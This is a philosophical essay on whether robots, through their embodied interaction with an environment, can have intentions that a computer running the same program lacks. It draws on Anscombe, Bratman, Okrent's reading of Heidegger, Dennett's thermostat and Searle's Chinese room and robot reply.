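# Whether robots, unlike computers, can have intentions through their relation to an environment

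## What intention, robot and computer mean in the question

Philosophers of mind and action have long asked whether a machine can have intentions. A machine's intentions might lie in its program or hardware, or in how it interacts with its surroundings over time. If they lie in that interaction, a robot might have intentions that a computer running the same program lacks.

A small wheeled robot is running low on battery. Its controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, steers it across a room, around a chair and onto its charger. An engineer logs every sensor reading and later plays the log into the same controller on a desktop computer with no motors attached. If the controller is deterministic and starts from the same internal state, it goes through the same steps and issues the same commands. Yet it sounds odd to say that the desktop computer was trying to reach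 the charger, while it sounds natural to say this of the robot.

The code is the same in both cases, and the hardware could be too, since the engineer could replay the log on the robot's own chip. But the commands have different effects. In the room, a command to turn left changes what the camera picks up next, and if someone had pushed the chair further into the robot's path, the robot would have steered wider. During playback, the next reading is already in the log, whatever the controller does.

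But the playback removes both the body and the loop that runs from command to surroundings and back to the sensors. If the engineer instead connects the controller to a simulated room, there is still no body, but each command changes the next reading, and a simulated chair in the way leads to a detour. Someone who thinks the robot has an intention and the playback doesn't still has to decide whether the simulation has one.

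### Intention and intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) traces the word to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something, and lists beliefs, fears, sentences, charts and computer programs among the things that can be about other things. An intention is the narrower state of being set on bringing something about. Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007) treats intentions as one type of mental state that exhibits intentionality, no more essential to it than beliefs are.

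So a machine could have states that are about a charger without intending to reach it. A car's fuel gauge, an example from Speaks, is about the petrol in the tank, but nobody supposes that the gauge intends anything.

The dispute about machines also depends on where aboutness comes from. Speaks defines original intentionality as intentionality that no other intentional phenomenon explains. Derived intentionality comes from something that already has intentionality. For example, ink marks are about Napoleon because people use them to talk about Napoleon. Dennett and Haugeland apply the distinction to a series of artefacts. An encyclopedia is about things only because people made it for their own use, and it remains a tool when someone loads it into a computer that answers typed questions. A chess computer has a goal of sorts and internal states about the position on the board, but on the usual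 view these also derive from its makers.

Dennett and Haugeland's coin detector is closer to the robot and the playback. An American factory builds the detector to accept US quarters, and it enters a certain internal state whenever a quarter drops in. Somebody then installs it in Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal. The mechanism hasn't changed, but a US quarter now counts as a slug and accepting one counts as a mistake. The new surroundings have changed what the state is about. But the surroundings that matter here are the purposes of owners and users, so believers in original intentionality (Dennett and Haugeland name John Searle and Jerry Fodor among them) would insist that the detector itself means nothing.

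A relation to an environment can therefore fix what a machine's states are about while that aboutness remains derived. The charger example raises the same worry, because the desire for a full battery was the engineers'. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes a parallel distinction for action, on which a sceptic can hold that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. Dennett has questioned whether people have original intentionality either. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his discussion does not establish that the contents of thoughts are derived. If Dennett is right, getting its goals from elsewhere does not by itself set a robot apart from a person.

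### Acting with an intention and intending to act later

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention: intending to do something in the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. One can occur without another. For example, a reviewer may intend to write about a book she has not yet opened.

The difference between acting with an intention and intending to act later matters for machines. A robot rolling towards its charger may be acting with an intention. Another robot stands idle at noon, with an entry in memory that will send it to the charger at six. If it has an intention, it is one for later, and the robot's current interaction with the room is the same as that of an idle robot without the entry.

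Elizabeth Anscombe started with an action and the descriptions that apply to it. In her best-known case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells, a man moves his arms up and down, and so operates a pump, fills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. Asking him "Why?" at each step brings out the next description. His action is intentional only under the descriptions he grasps. If he answers that he was not aware of pumping water, he was not pumping it intentionally.

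Anscombe also compared a shopper who carries a list with a detective who follows him and lists what is in the basket. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that when the list and basket disagree, the detective corrects the list and the shopper corrects the basket. The robot on its way to the charger is somewhat like the shopper. During playback, the controller may keep updating its map of the room, as the detective would, but it can no longer change what happens there. It is harder to say whether a robot ever grasps what it does under a description. As a modest substitute, Bridewell proposes to engineers in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems* that the system should be able to report which intentions it is carrying out at a given time.

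Donald Davidson explained intentional action by its causes. Berkich sets out the account as three conditions. A person does A with the intention of doing B if and only if

- she has a pro-attitude (roughly, a favourable attitude) towards doing B;
- she believes that by doing A she will do B;
- this attitude and this belief cause her to do A in the right way.

The account includes the phrase "in the right way" because of cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His attitude and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Some philosophers repair the account by requiring that the behaviour be sensitive to conditions. The climber's movement fails this requirement because his hands would have slipped in the same way if the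 rope had been stickier. Others require that the desire keep guiding the movement after starting it. Both repairs bring the surroundings into an account that began with inner causes, and both identify what the playback lacks. Neither supplies the pro-attitude and the belief, so a defender of robot intentions must also show that the robot has those.

Michael Bratman objected that wanting and believing do not settle what a person will do. Someone may find Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive for a holiday. Once she forms the intention to go to Daytona Beach, she can stop deliberating and start reasoning about hotels. For Bratman, intentions are commitments that control conduct, resist reconsideration and lead to further reasoning about means. Computer scientists took up the idea in belief-desire-intention frameworks, which define the three states formally and guide the design of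 software. Bridewell warns that these terms mean much less there than in everyday psychology. He would expect more of a robot. If it came to a door it could not open, it should build a tool, acquire a new skill, ask people nearby for help or make another plan.

Bratman's account is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the idea that intention lies in a system's relation to its environment, because a commitment made today about next week looks like a state in the head or a record in memory. One can reply that the record is a commitment only because of what the system later does with it. Some of Anscombe's followers go further and hold that to intend to do something is already to be in the process of doing it, however little has happened so far. They have trouble explaining plans that need no preparation, such as a plan to blink at three tomorrow afternoon.

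### Programs, computers, software agents and robots

"Computer" can mean three things in this debate. A program is a set of instructions, whether or not a machine is running it. A running computer is a physical machine executing a program. A software agent is a program operating in a digital environment, such as a file system, a website or a simulated room. It takes in information, acts on it and receives the results. A robot has a physical body that it uses to sense and act on its surroundings, and it usually has a running computer inside.

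The contrast between robot and computer depends on what "computer" means. A program stored on a disk doesn't interact with anything. The desktop computer during playback is running, but its commands don't affect what it receives. In the simulated room, the same controller becomes a software agent, and its commands do affect what it receives. Most of the difficulty lies in comparing the robot with this software agent.

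### Five notions of embodiment

A software agent appears to lack a body, but theorists disagree about what having one means. In *Are Robots Embodied?*, Ziemke identifies five notions of embodiment in cognitive science and artificial intelligence, ordered roughly from least to most strict.

The loosest sense of embodiment is structural coupling. In the definition Ziemke takes from Quick and Dautenhahn, a system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some of E's possible states can disturb X's state and some of X's possible states can disturb E's state. Software agents easily meet this definition. So does a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, since the wind buffets it and it alters the wind's flow.

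Historical embodiment also requires that the system's present state result from its past interactions with its environment. Riegler, another of Ziemke's sources, requires a system to have become competent in the environment where it developed. He allows that programs can qualify, provided they organised themselves and were not explicitly designed.

Physical embodiment requires a body. Taken by itself this readmits the outcrop, and any running computer too, which is after all a lump of metal and silicon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks asked for more, namely sensors and actuators that connect the system to the physical world. Ziemke stops short of making this a separate notion, because it is difficult to say exactly how a sensor or a motor differs from any other channel of influence. (A keyboard would be a test case.)

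Historical and physical embodiment do not always occur together. Animals have both, but a program that has organised itself in a simulated world has the history without a body of its own. A newly built robot has a body but hardly any history.

Organismoid embodiment requires a body that resembles an organism's in form or in its senses. Humanoid robots are the ambitious version, but the resemblance can be slight. One wheeled robot, built to model how crickets respond to each other's calls, resembled a cricket only in that its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears. That spacing reduced the processing the robot needed to pick out certain sound frequencies.

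The strictest notion, organismic embodiment, requires a living body. It draws heavily on the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called living systems autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce the components they consist of. Cars and robots do not produce their own parts. Ziemke, writing in the early 2000s, grants that robots can learn and that artificial evolution can shape their bodies, but says that designers still decide what counts as success. He concludes that, with the technology of the time, only living things were embodied in this sense and robots still lacked intentionality of their own.

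This ordering is awkward for anyone who wants to separate robots from software. Structural coupling and historical embodiment include software agents, and organismic embodiment excludes robots. Only organismoid embodiment and Brooks's version of physical embodiment separate the two.

### The relational claim and the contrast claim

The case for robot intentions and against software intentions can now be set down in steps.

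1. A system's intention consists in its relation to an environment over time, not in its code or hardware alone. (This is the relational claim.)
2. Only a system with a body can stand in that relation.
3. Robots have the right kind of body and can meet whatever else the relation demands.
4. Therefore robots can stand in that relation, and software without a body cannot. (This is the contrast claim.)

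Without the premise about bodies, the contrast claim does not follow from the relational claim. Suppose the relation requires only that the system's outputs change its environment, that these changes show up in its later inputs, and that the system keeps adjusting until a certain outcome holds. A program that moves old files off a disk until enough space is free has that relation to the file system. If a user fills the disk again halfway through, the program moves more files.

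One could reasonably object that this reading is too thin because a file-moving program has no intentions. The relation would then have to include more, perhaps a long history of interaction or some need of the system's own, but someone would still have to show that only a body can provide it. The premise about robots could also fail separately if intentions require a living body, since robots would then lack them just as software does.

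Ordinary relations hold between things that exist, but a person can want something that doesn't exist, such as a two-ton diamond, in Dennett and Haugeland's example. Similarly, a robot may set off for a charger that someone carried away an hour ago. So the claim that robots can have intentions through a relation should be about their relation to the environment in which they act, not to the object they are seeking, which may be missing.

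No single author seems to defend both claims about intention. The cognitive scientist and philosopher Mark Bickhard comes nearest. His *Robots and Representations* argues that designing complex interactive systems, which he equates with robots, inherently yields a form of representation, and arguably the form from which all others derive. In *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, an interview with Faggella (2015), he said that cognition arises in systems that interact with the world and do not merely process inputs from it, and he gave robots and animals as examples. But his subject is representation and cognition, so his claims concern intentionality rather than intention. He also does not think that robots, as people now conceive of them, are thinking machines. Emerj's account of his views mentions robots that detect a falling battery charge and plug themselves in, but gives the objection that almost every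 part of such a robot is, like a rock, in thermodynamic equilibrium.

The combined argument has to draw on several traditions. The philosophy of action provides accounts of intention, and Mark Okrent has argued for a version of the relational claim. Bickhard's work connects interaction with aboutness. Brooks's robotics adds the demand for sensors and actuators, and Maturana and Varela's biology adds the idea of structural coupling. These traditions disagree about the premise needed to contrast robots with computers. Franklin, whom Ziemke quotes on structural coupling, held that software with no body in the usual physical sense could still be embodied.

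## The argument that intention is a relation to an environment over time

### Why code and hardware look like the wrong places

Someone looking for a machine's intention in its program often can't tell from the program alone what it is for, even though the program settles what the machine does. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) observed that the mechanism inside a thermostat could go through the same steps to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, if someone attached it to different input and output devices.

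The purpose of a program also decides whether it is working correctly. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, takes a short program that reads two numbers and prints their greatest common divisor. He sets it beside the usual definition, on which z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if z divides both and no larger number does. The definition describes a relation between three numbers and mentions no program. It becomes a specification only when someone decides that the program must conform to it. If P(x, y, z) means that the program returns z for the inputs x and y, the program is correct when

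for all x, y and z, if P(x, y, z) then Gcd(x, y, z).

Suppose someone finds the same program on a piece of paper, does not know what it does, and runs it on a few inputs. She guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition and the condition are the same as before, but the definition is now her theory of the program. If the program prints 5 for 12 and 18, she will give up the theory, whereas the programmer would have repaired the program. Anscombe's detective and shopper differ in the same way over their lists.

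Turner finds the same choice with hardware. An abstract machine is a mathematical description of states and of the operations that lead from one to another. An engineer who uses it as a blueprint needs a mapping G from physical states to abstract ones, such that each physical operation o mirrors an abstract operation p:

G(o(a, b)) = p(G(a), G(b)).

The equation holds if performing the physical operation and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then performing the abstract operation. If it fails, the engineer rejects the physical machine. A scientist who uses an abstract machine to describe an existing device needs a similar mapping in the other direction, and if that fails, she corrects the description. Inspecting the device won't show whether the device or the description is at fault, and neither will reading the text of a program. Turner (2013), in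 *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, had already argued that symbols alone do not determine when a program is correct, because the language also needs a meaning.

This shows that a program's purpose lies outside its code and hardware, but in Turner's examples the purpose comes from people, who decide what has to conform to what. A sceptic about machine intentions could accept this and conclude that the only intentions involved are the programmers'. The relational claim needs a further argument that a system's own interactions with its environment can give its behaviour a purpose.

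### Building a house that never gets built

Mark Okrent offered such a reason in 1996, in a reading of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He was arguing with Hubert Dreyfus, who had used Heidegger to conclude that a digital computer is very unlikely ever to think. Okrent uses "having intentions" broadly, to mean having any states that are about something, so his argument mainly concerns intentionality. It also bears on intention in the narrow sense, because he takes goal-directed action as the basic case and explains beliefs and perceptions through it.

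The argument begins with goals that nobody reaches. A woman sets out to build a house but runs out of money after laying the foundations. She was aiming at something that wasn't there, like the robot whose charger someone has carried away, so her aiming can't be an ordinary relation between her and a house.

One familiar answer is that she has a mental representation of a house, which exists even though the house doesn't. Okrent replies, on Heidegger's behalf, that although this gives her a real relation to her representation, someone still has to explain how the representation relates to a merely possible house. Until someone does, he thinks it reasonable to look for another account.

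He looks at the work itself. She measures the plot, digs trenches, pours concrete and orders timber. The plot, the trenches and the timber merchant all exist, and she has real dealings with them. On Okrent's account, her motions count as an attempt to build a house if and only if they are coordinated in the right way with

- one another;
- the environment in which they occur;
- their effects on that environment;
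- the social norms for using tools to build houses.

The list does not include the finished house, so the house need never exist. The account also allows for mistakes, provided that she generally uses the right types of thing for the right types of end. Satisfying the account takes time, because a single swing of a hammer could be part of building a house, wrecking one or trying out the hammer, and only what comes before and after determines which.

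The norms on the list reflect Heidegger's view of tools. A hammer makes a good paperweight, but someone who uses it only to hold down paper isn't using it as hammers should be used. A defective hammer is still a hammer because of its place in a network of uses, in which hammers are for driving nails, nails for fastening boards, and boards for the frame of a house. One builder's purposes can't determine how people should use hammers, so Heidegger attributes these norms to social practice.

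A tiger hunting its prey has a goal but no tools, and Okrent acknowledges that for Heidegger it would fall short of full intentionality. He suspects that Heidegger had language in mind, since speakers also have to use words as people should use them. A reader who thinks the tiger obviously intends to catch its prey could drop the requirement of social norms and keep the others. Intending would still be a way of dealing with one's surroundings, but the account would no longer be Heidegger's.

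Okrent admits that the relations he appeals to have to be described in terms of purposes and norms. If we say that motions are coordinated "in the right way" for building a house, we are already saying something about what they are for. He therefore hasn't explained directedness without presupposing it, and a believer in mental representations may feel entitled to leave one notion unexplained too. Still, Okrent has described a case in which someone is directed at something nonexistent through her dealings with existing things.

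### Two conclusions about computers

Okrent concludes that no program could define what it is to have intentions. A program lays down what a system will do. On Heidegger's account, having intentions means doing, by and large, what one should do, and doing it because one should. Rules about what a system will do don't tell us what it should do. There is a similar gap with goals. The builder can work towards a house that she never completes, and someone else can bring about a result without having aimed at it, so even a full table of inputs and outputs would leave out what the behaviour was for. (Searle's Chinese room argument has a similar structure, but Searle's reasons depend on consciousness and Okrent's do not.)

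He also concludes that a digital computer might still have intentions. The descriptions "it follows this program" and "it acts as it should, given these social practices" are logically independent, so both can be true of the same thing. Similarly, a piece of gold can be a wedding ring even though no chemical formula defines what a wedding ring is.

Dreyfus might answer that intentions require consciousness and that machines following formal rules can't be conscious. Okrent finds no argument for either claim in Heidegger. He takes more seriously the reply that no formal rules can capture what a person should do. If that is right, a machine that moved exactly as a person does in every situation might still not have her intentions. A change in the surrounding social practices could even change whether the machine had any intentions, while its movements stayed the same. Okrent accepts this, but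 points out that it only stops us from inferring intentions from matching movements and doesn't show that the machine lacks them. He thinks the only way to find out is to try to build such a machine.

This supports the relational claim that whether a system running a given program has intentions depends on how it deals with the tools, materials and practices around it. The playback on the desktop computer fails Okrent's conditions because its commands don't affect anything it is supposed to be steering through.

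Okrent gives no argument for the premise about bodies on which the contrast claim depends. Okrent's list does not include having a body, though Heidegger's examples are of people working with their hands, and one could insist that a computer with intentions would need hands too. Suppose a software agent works on a shared collection of code. It edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, and it follows the project's conventions for labelling changes. Its outputs are coordinated with one another, with the files and with the effects of its earlier edits, and the conventions are social norms. It is hard to say whether the agent follows them because it should, but it is equally hard to say whether the robot acts as it does because it should, since it gets to its charger but may not understand what chargers are for.

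### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett reaches a related view without Heidegger's social norms. He describes three ways to predict what something will do. The first uses its physical makeup and the laws of physics. The second uses its design, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside it. The third, the intentional stance, treats it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and expects it to act on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense.

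A simple thermostat is at the bottom of the scale. One might say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but it has no concept of heat. Dennett therefore replaces the concepts in its beliefs with letters. It can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. As long as the thermostat controls a boiler, we can read the letters as being about a room and its temperature. But the same states could equally be about the tank or the train if the thermostat were connected to one of those instead.

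Dennett then gives the thermostat more connections to the world. He adds an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also now chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer ways to interpret the letters, because the device would suit fewer other jobs. A device that buys boiler fuel and watches for huddled occupants would be no use for controlling a train. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though never in principle, and Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

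Dennett calls the result a "two-way constraint" between device and environment. If the enriched device stays in one state, it will work properly only in a very specific environment. If someone moves it to a different environment, it senses the change and enters a new state that suits its new surroundings. Dennett sees no point on the scale at which real representation suddenly begins. Household robots would be further along than thermostats, and people much further along than robots.

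Dennett's account also covers what is inside the device. An eye with general uses needs complicated machinery behind it, and Dennett says his test severely restricts how a believer can be built. But the machinery alone doesn't determine which boiler a belief is about, because that also depends on which boiler the device is connected to. This fits the claim that intention is a relation to an environment.

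Dennett's thermostat example gives little support to the claim that robots can have intentions and computers can't. The thermostat's eye has to be in the room, but the device could learn geography and order fuel over the internet without a body. Dennett also takes the intentional stance towards a chess computer, which leaves a knight alone because it would eventually lose a rook by taking it. A household robot would probably have more varied connections to its environment than a chess program, and so more definite beliefs. But this is a difference of degree, and a well-connected software agent could have more connections than a simple robot. Dennett is also writing about belief and desire, and he gets to intention only by predicting that a system will act on them. This fits the robot rolling towards its charger better than the long-term commitments that interested Bratman.

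### How much depends on an interpreter

Dennett says that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. Whether something is a believer therefore need not depend on who is predicting its behaviour, even if being a believer is a matter of being predictable in a certain way. One could say that the lectern in Dennett's lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so predict that it will stay put. But everyone already knew that it would, so the stance adds nothing. With people, and often with animals and computers, the stance yields predictions that nobody could get in any other practical way.

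Dennett considers an objection from Robert Nozick that we may need the intentional stance only because human predictors are limited. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that Martians who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern, which can be described only from the intentional stance.

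For Dennett, a system can have beliefs and goals without anyone interpreting it. A robot alone in a warehouse would have whatever goals someone taking the intentional stance would successfully attribute to it. There may be no fact about exactly what a confused or malfunctioning system believes, and two interpretations may work equally well. Dennett regards this indeterminacy as an objective feature of the system too.

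Other accounts give interpreters a larger role. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. The dissertation *How Beliefs are like Colors* holds that to believe something is to live in a pattern that an actual attributor identifies with taking the world to be a certain way. If the same were true of intentions, then for a robot to have them, its environment would have to include people who attribute intentions, not just rooms and chargers.

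Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on jbkjr's essay, objected that the stance's past success gives no reason to expect it to work in situations unlike any observed so far, unless one also knows something about how the system works or how it came about. jbkjr agreed that assumptions about the system are needed, but kept the stance as an account of what people mean by "agent".

Jonathan Bennett would attribute intentions to fewer systems. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, triggered by different sensory inputs. No single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those cases, so it is informative to say that the animal wants food. With a simple thermostat, one mechanism explains everything that a want would be invoked to explain. By this test, a robot that always reached its charger by the same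 simple reflex would fail as the thermostat does, even though the robot has a body.

### Depending on a relation without consisting in one

One can accept all these connections and still deny that intention consists in them. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse a number of philosophers of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that something is part of a thinker's thinking because it interacts closely with the thinker. The neurons leading to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. A pencil doesn't start thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 when a mathematician picks it up.

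They are criticizing the extended mind hypothesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, on which a notebook that someone always carries and trusts could be part of his memory. But one can make the same complaint about the relational claim. The robot's steering depends on where the chair is, but it doesn't follow that the chair, or the robot's interaction with it, is part of the robot's intention. The intention might be entirely in the controller, and the room might merely affect it, much as the weather affects a walker's plans.

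A defender can reply that where something is differs from what makes it the thing it is. A banknote in someone's wallet is money because of how banks and shoppers treat such notes, yet no bank is part of the note. Similarly, an intention could be a state of the robot that counts as an intention only because of how the robot deals with its surroundings. The chair would then not be part of the robot's mind, and the pencil example would not apply.

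The banknote example doesn't show that intentions are like this, but Okrent has a separate argument that they are. He argues that an agent's dealings with real things are the only way anyone has found to make sense of being directed at something that doesn't exist. He doesn't infer that tools and materials are part of intentions merely because they influence them. His argument would be much weaker if someone developed a satisfactory theory of mental representation.

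Clark replies, in the same volume as Adams and Aizawa's chapter, that they look for thinking in the wrong place. A single neuron in a monkey's visual system can be part of a monkey that thinks there is a spiral in front of it, even though the neuron itself doesn't think so. Clark wants to know when something becomes part of a thinking system, and he allows that only some kinds of coupling are enough. He argues that the notebook qualifies because its owner can use its contents as easily and automatically as people usually use their memories. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, objects that arguments of this type, which rely on sameness of function, either count far too many things as parts of a thinking system or leave the two sides unable to agree on how finely to compare the functions.

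Adams and Aizawa identify cognition by the nature of the process rather than by coupling. They propose that cognition consists of certain sorts of causal process that involve non-derived content, and that on present evidence these processes occur in brains and not outside them. They concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. If they are right, their view undermines the contrast claim as much as the relational claim, because neither robots nor software would have the right sort of process.

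### Intentions without action

Okrent's main example is a person at work, but many intentions involve no work. A woman lying in bed intends to get up in five minutes. A patient with a paralysed arm tries to raise it. Someone intends to plant an orchard next year but has done nothing yet.

Okrent holds that only a being that acts can have intentions, and that its other states get their content from their connections with what it does. He doesn't hold that every intention is an action, so the woman in bed is no problem for his view. She acted yesterday and will soon act again, and her intention is about getting up because of its part in what she does next. Clark says something similar in his reply to Adams and Aizawa, that a stored belief already involves a reference to what would happen if it came into use. The same reply applies to the robot that stands idle at noon.

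Total paralysis is a harder case. If a patient will never move again, nothing she does in future can give her plans their content. A defender could appeal to her past, as theories that explain content by history do, but that won't help with someone who has been paralysed from birth. The defender could instead appeal to what the patient would do if her nerves worked. But the desktop computer running the playback would also steer the robot to its charger if someone connected it to the sensors and motors. If it is enough that a system would act when properly connected, the playback may have an intention too. Otherwise, the patient seems to have none, which is hard to believe.

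The best reply is probably that the patient is still interacting with her surroundings. She looks around, understands what people tell her and changes her plans when the news is bad, whereas the desktop computer gets only readings that were already fixed in the log. This reply works for patients who can perceive things or communicate. A patient who could do neither would differ from the playback only in her history and in what is going on inside her.

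The orchard raises a different problem, because the would-be planter can commit herself to it, in Bratman's sense, before she does anything about it. Her past and future dealings with the world may explain why her thoughts are about soil and trees, but they don't obviously explain the difference between intending to plant the orchard and merely liking the idea. That difference seems to lie in how the plan works in her thinking. The relational claim can allow for this only if an intention depends partly on how a system is organised inside.

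### Starting from inner states instead

Fodor and Searle have a simpler explanation of these cases. As Okrent notes, they agree about little else, but both think that actions are directed at goals because of the inner states that cause them. On this view, the builder's hammering is directed at a house because she already intends to build one. If she were paralyzed, she would still have that intention but couldn't carry it out.

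Their view also handles actions that look the same. Suppose two neighbours dig identical trenches one morning, one for a house and the other for a garden wall, and both fall ill and never go back to work. Nothing in the digging itself distinguishes them. Okrent could say that one would have gone on to build a house and the other a wall, or that they had different dealings with builders' merchants and planning offices. But if neither had yet spoken to anyone, it is natural to think that they would have built different things because they had different plans in mind.

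Fodor and Searle, in turn, need to explain how an inner state comes to be about a house that doesn't exist. Fodor proposed a theory of content, which Adams and Aizawa mention as one option. Roughly, a mental symbol means "dog" if dogs cause it and if anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. Whether or not the theory succeeds, it makes content depend on causal connections between symbols and things outside the head. Fodor and Okrent can therefore agree that aboutness involves a relation to the world. They disagree about whether that relation holds between inner symbols and kinds of thing, or between a whole agent and the things it is working with.

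Dennett is somewhere in between. He expects some version of the idea that brains contain a language-like code to turn out right, mainly because nobody has thought of another way for a finite brain to cope with so many possible inputs and tasks. But he insists that this is a hypothesis about what produces the pattern in people's behaviour, and that one can doubt it without doubting the pattern. He also thinks that an inner feature is a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour. An engineer could therefore be right to call an entry in the robot's memory a representation of the charger, but she would have to know how the robot uses that entry.

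## Thought experiments that connect a program to the world

Philosophers often test claims like Okrent's and Dennett's on imaginary cases. They change how a system connects to the world, by giving a program a body or changing a brain's past or surroundings, while keeping the program or brain itself the same. They then ask whether the system would now understand, mean or intend something different. The verdicts are limited evidence, because nobody has observed the cases and a verdict is hard to interpret if two things changed together. Most of the cases were also first designed to test understanding or meaning, so the verdicts may not apply to intention.

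### A man inside a robot

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to the claim that a program could understand stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that could be given, for example, a story about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't say so.

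Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He follows the rules as a computer would run a program, yet he understands nothing of the story. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

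Searle heard the robot reply at Yale. Its proponents accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but they propose putting it inside a robot that sees through a television camera and acts with arms and legs. They argue that this robot would have genuine understanding and other mental states because it would do something very much like walking about, hammering nails, eating and drinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains the idea's appeal by noting that most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, made or tasted one, or have heard others relate hamburgers to things they already know.

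Searle first points out that the reply "tacitly concedes" that cognition is more than manipulating symbols, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. A defender of the relational claim can accept this, because Searle was arguing against the view that the right program is sufficient for a mind, which the defender also rejects.

Searle then imagines himself inside the robot. He receives more Chinese characters, some of which now come from the robot's camera, and some of the characters he sends out work the motors in its arms and legs. He doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes, so he understands no more than before. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

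Most of this concerns understanding, but Searle mentions intention when he answers a further reply, in which the robot also has a simulated human brain. He grants that people could not resist attributing mental states to a robot that behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, but says they would stop once they learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols he couldn't read. The man does not see what the robot's camera picks up, and he "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm".

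That is surely right about the man. By Anscombe's test, he isn't moving the arm intentionally, because he doesn't know that there is an arm. But he has only taken over the controller's job, and a defender of robot intentions can claim that the robot has intentions without claiming that the controller has any by itself.

### The part and the whole

Margaret Boden argued against Searle that people, not their brains, understand English and see bean sprouts, although their brains make this possible. She concluded that it is a category mistake to look for the robot's understanding in the man who does the work of its brain.

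Dennett similarly said that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle replied that one might as well say "I digest pizza" and deny that one's stomach does. Dennett answered in The New York Review of Books that the choice of verb matters, since nobody's stomach eats pizza and no part of a person enjoys it. Intending seems closer to enjoying than to digesting, since it would be odd to ask which part of a person intends to catch a train.

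Boden's objection therefore applies to intention as well as to meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside, following his notebooks. Searle isn't guilty of anything, because he isn't the agent, but it doesn't follow that the robot is the agent. A runaway crane could do similar damage without anyone intending it. Boden's objection removes one argument against robot intentions but gives no positive reason to believe in them.

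Searle answered people who said that the whole room understands Chinese by imagining that he memorised the rules, did all the work in his head and walked about outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He relies on the same reasoning to deny that the robot as a whole has intentional states, but it is less convincing there, because to absorb the robot he would also have to take over its dealings with the world. The characters would have to come from what was in front of him, and his answers would have to move his own limbs. Tim Crane argued that if Searle started acting in the world of Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols mean.

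Crane took this to show that thinking can't be symbol manipulation alone. But Searle would arrive among Chinese speakers with curiosity, plans and a language of his own. His success would show that someone who already has intentions can learn what symbols mean by acting, but not that acting could give intentions to something that had none.

### The right causal connections

Jerry Fodor defended a version of the robot reply in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. He thought a robot could have beliefs if its inner symbols had the right causal connections to the world, and that connections passing through a man sitting in its head are not the right ones. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections are right, but he argued that Searle had shown only that one kind fails and had inferred from this that all kinds do.

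The man inside also raises a problem for the relational claim. Suppose he works fast and never makes a mistake. The robot then hammers nails, picks up the ones it drops and straightens the crooked ones exactly as it did with a computer inside. If its intention consists only in these dealings with nails and boards, it intends to fix the boards in both cases or in neither. A defender of the claim has to accept that the robot has this intention even with an uncomprehending man inside, or add a condition about how the system works internally.

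In practice the man would be far too slow, which gives defenders of the relational claim another reply. Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature has to work out what is changing around it in time to respond. A robot that takes a year to decide what to do about a falling plank isn't dealing with the plank as a carpenter does. Tim Maudlin denied that slowness rules out thinking. Both could be right if a slow system can think but can't act on much in a world that changes quickly.

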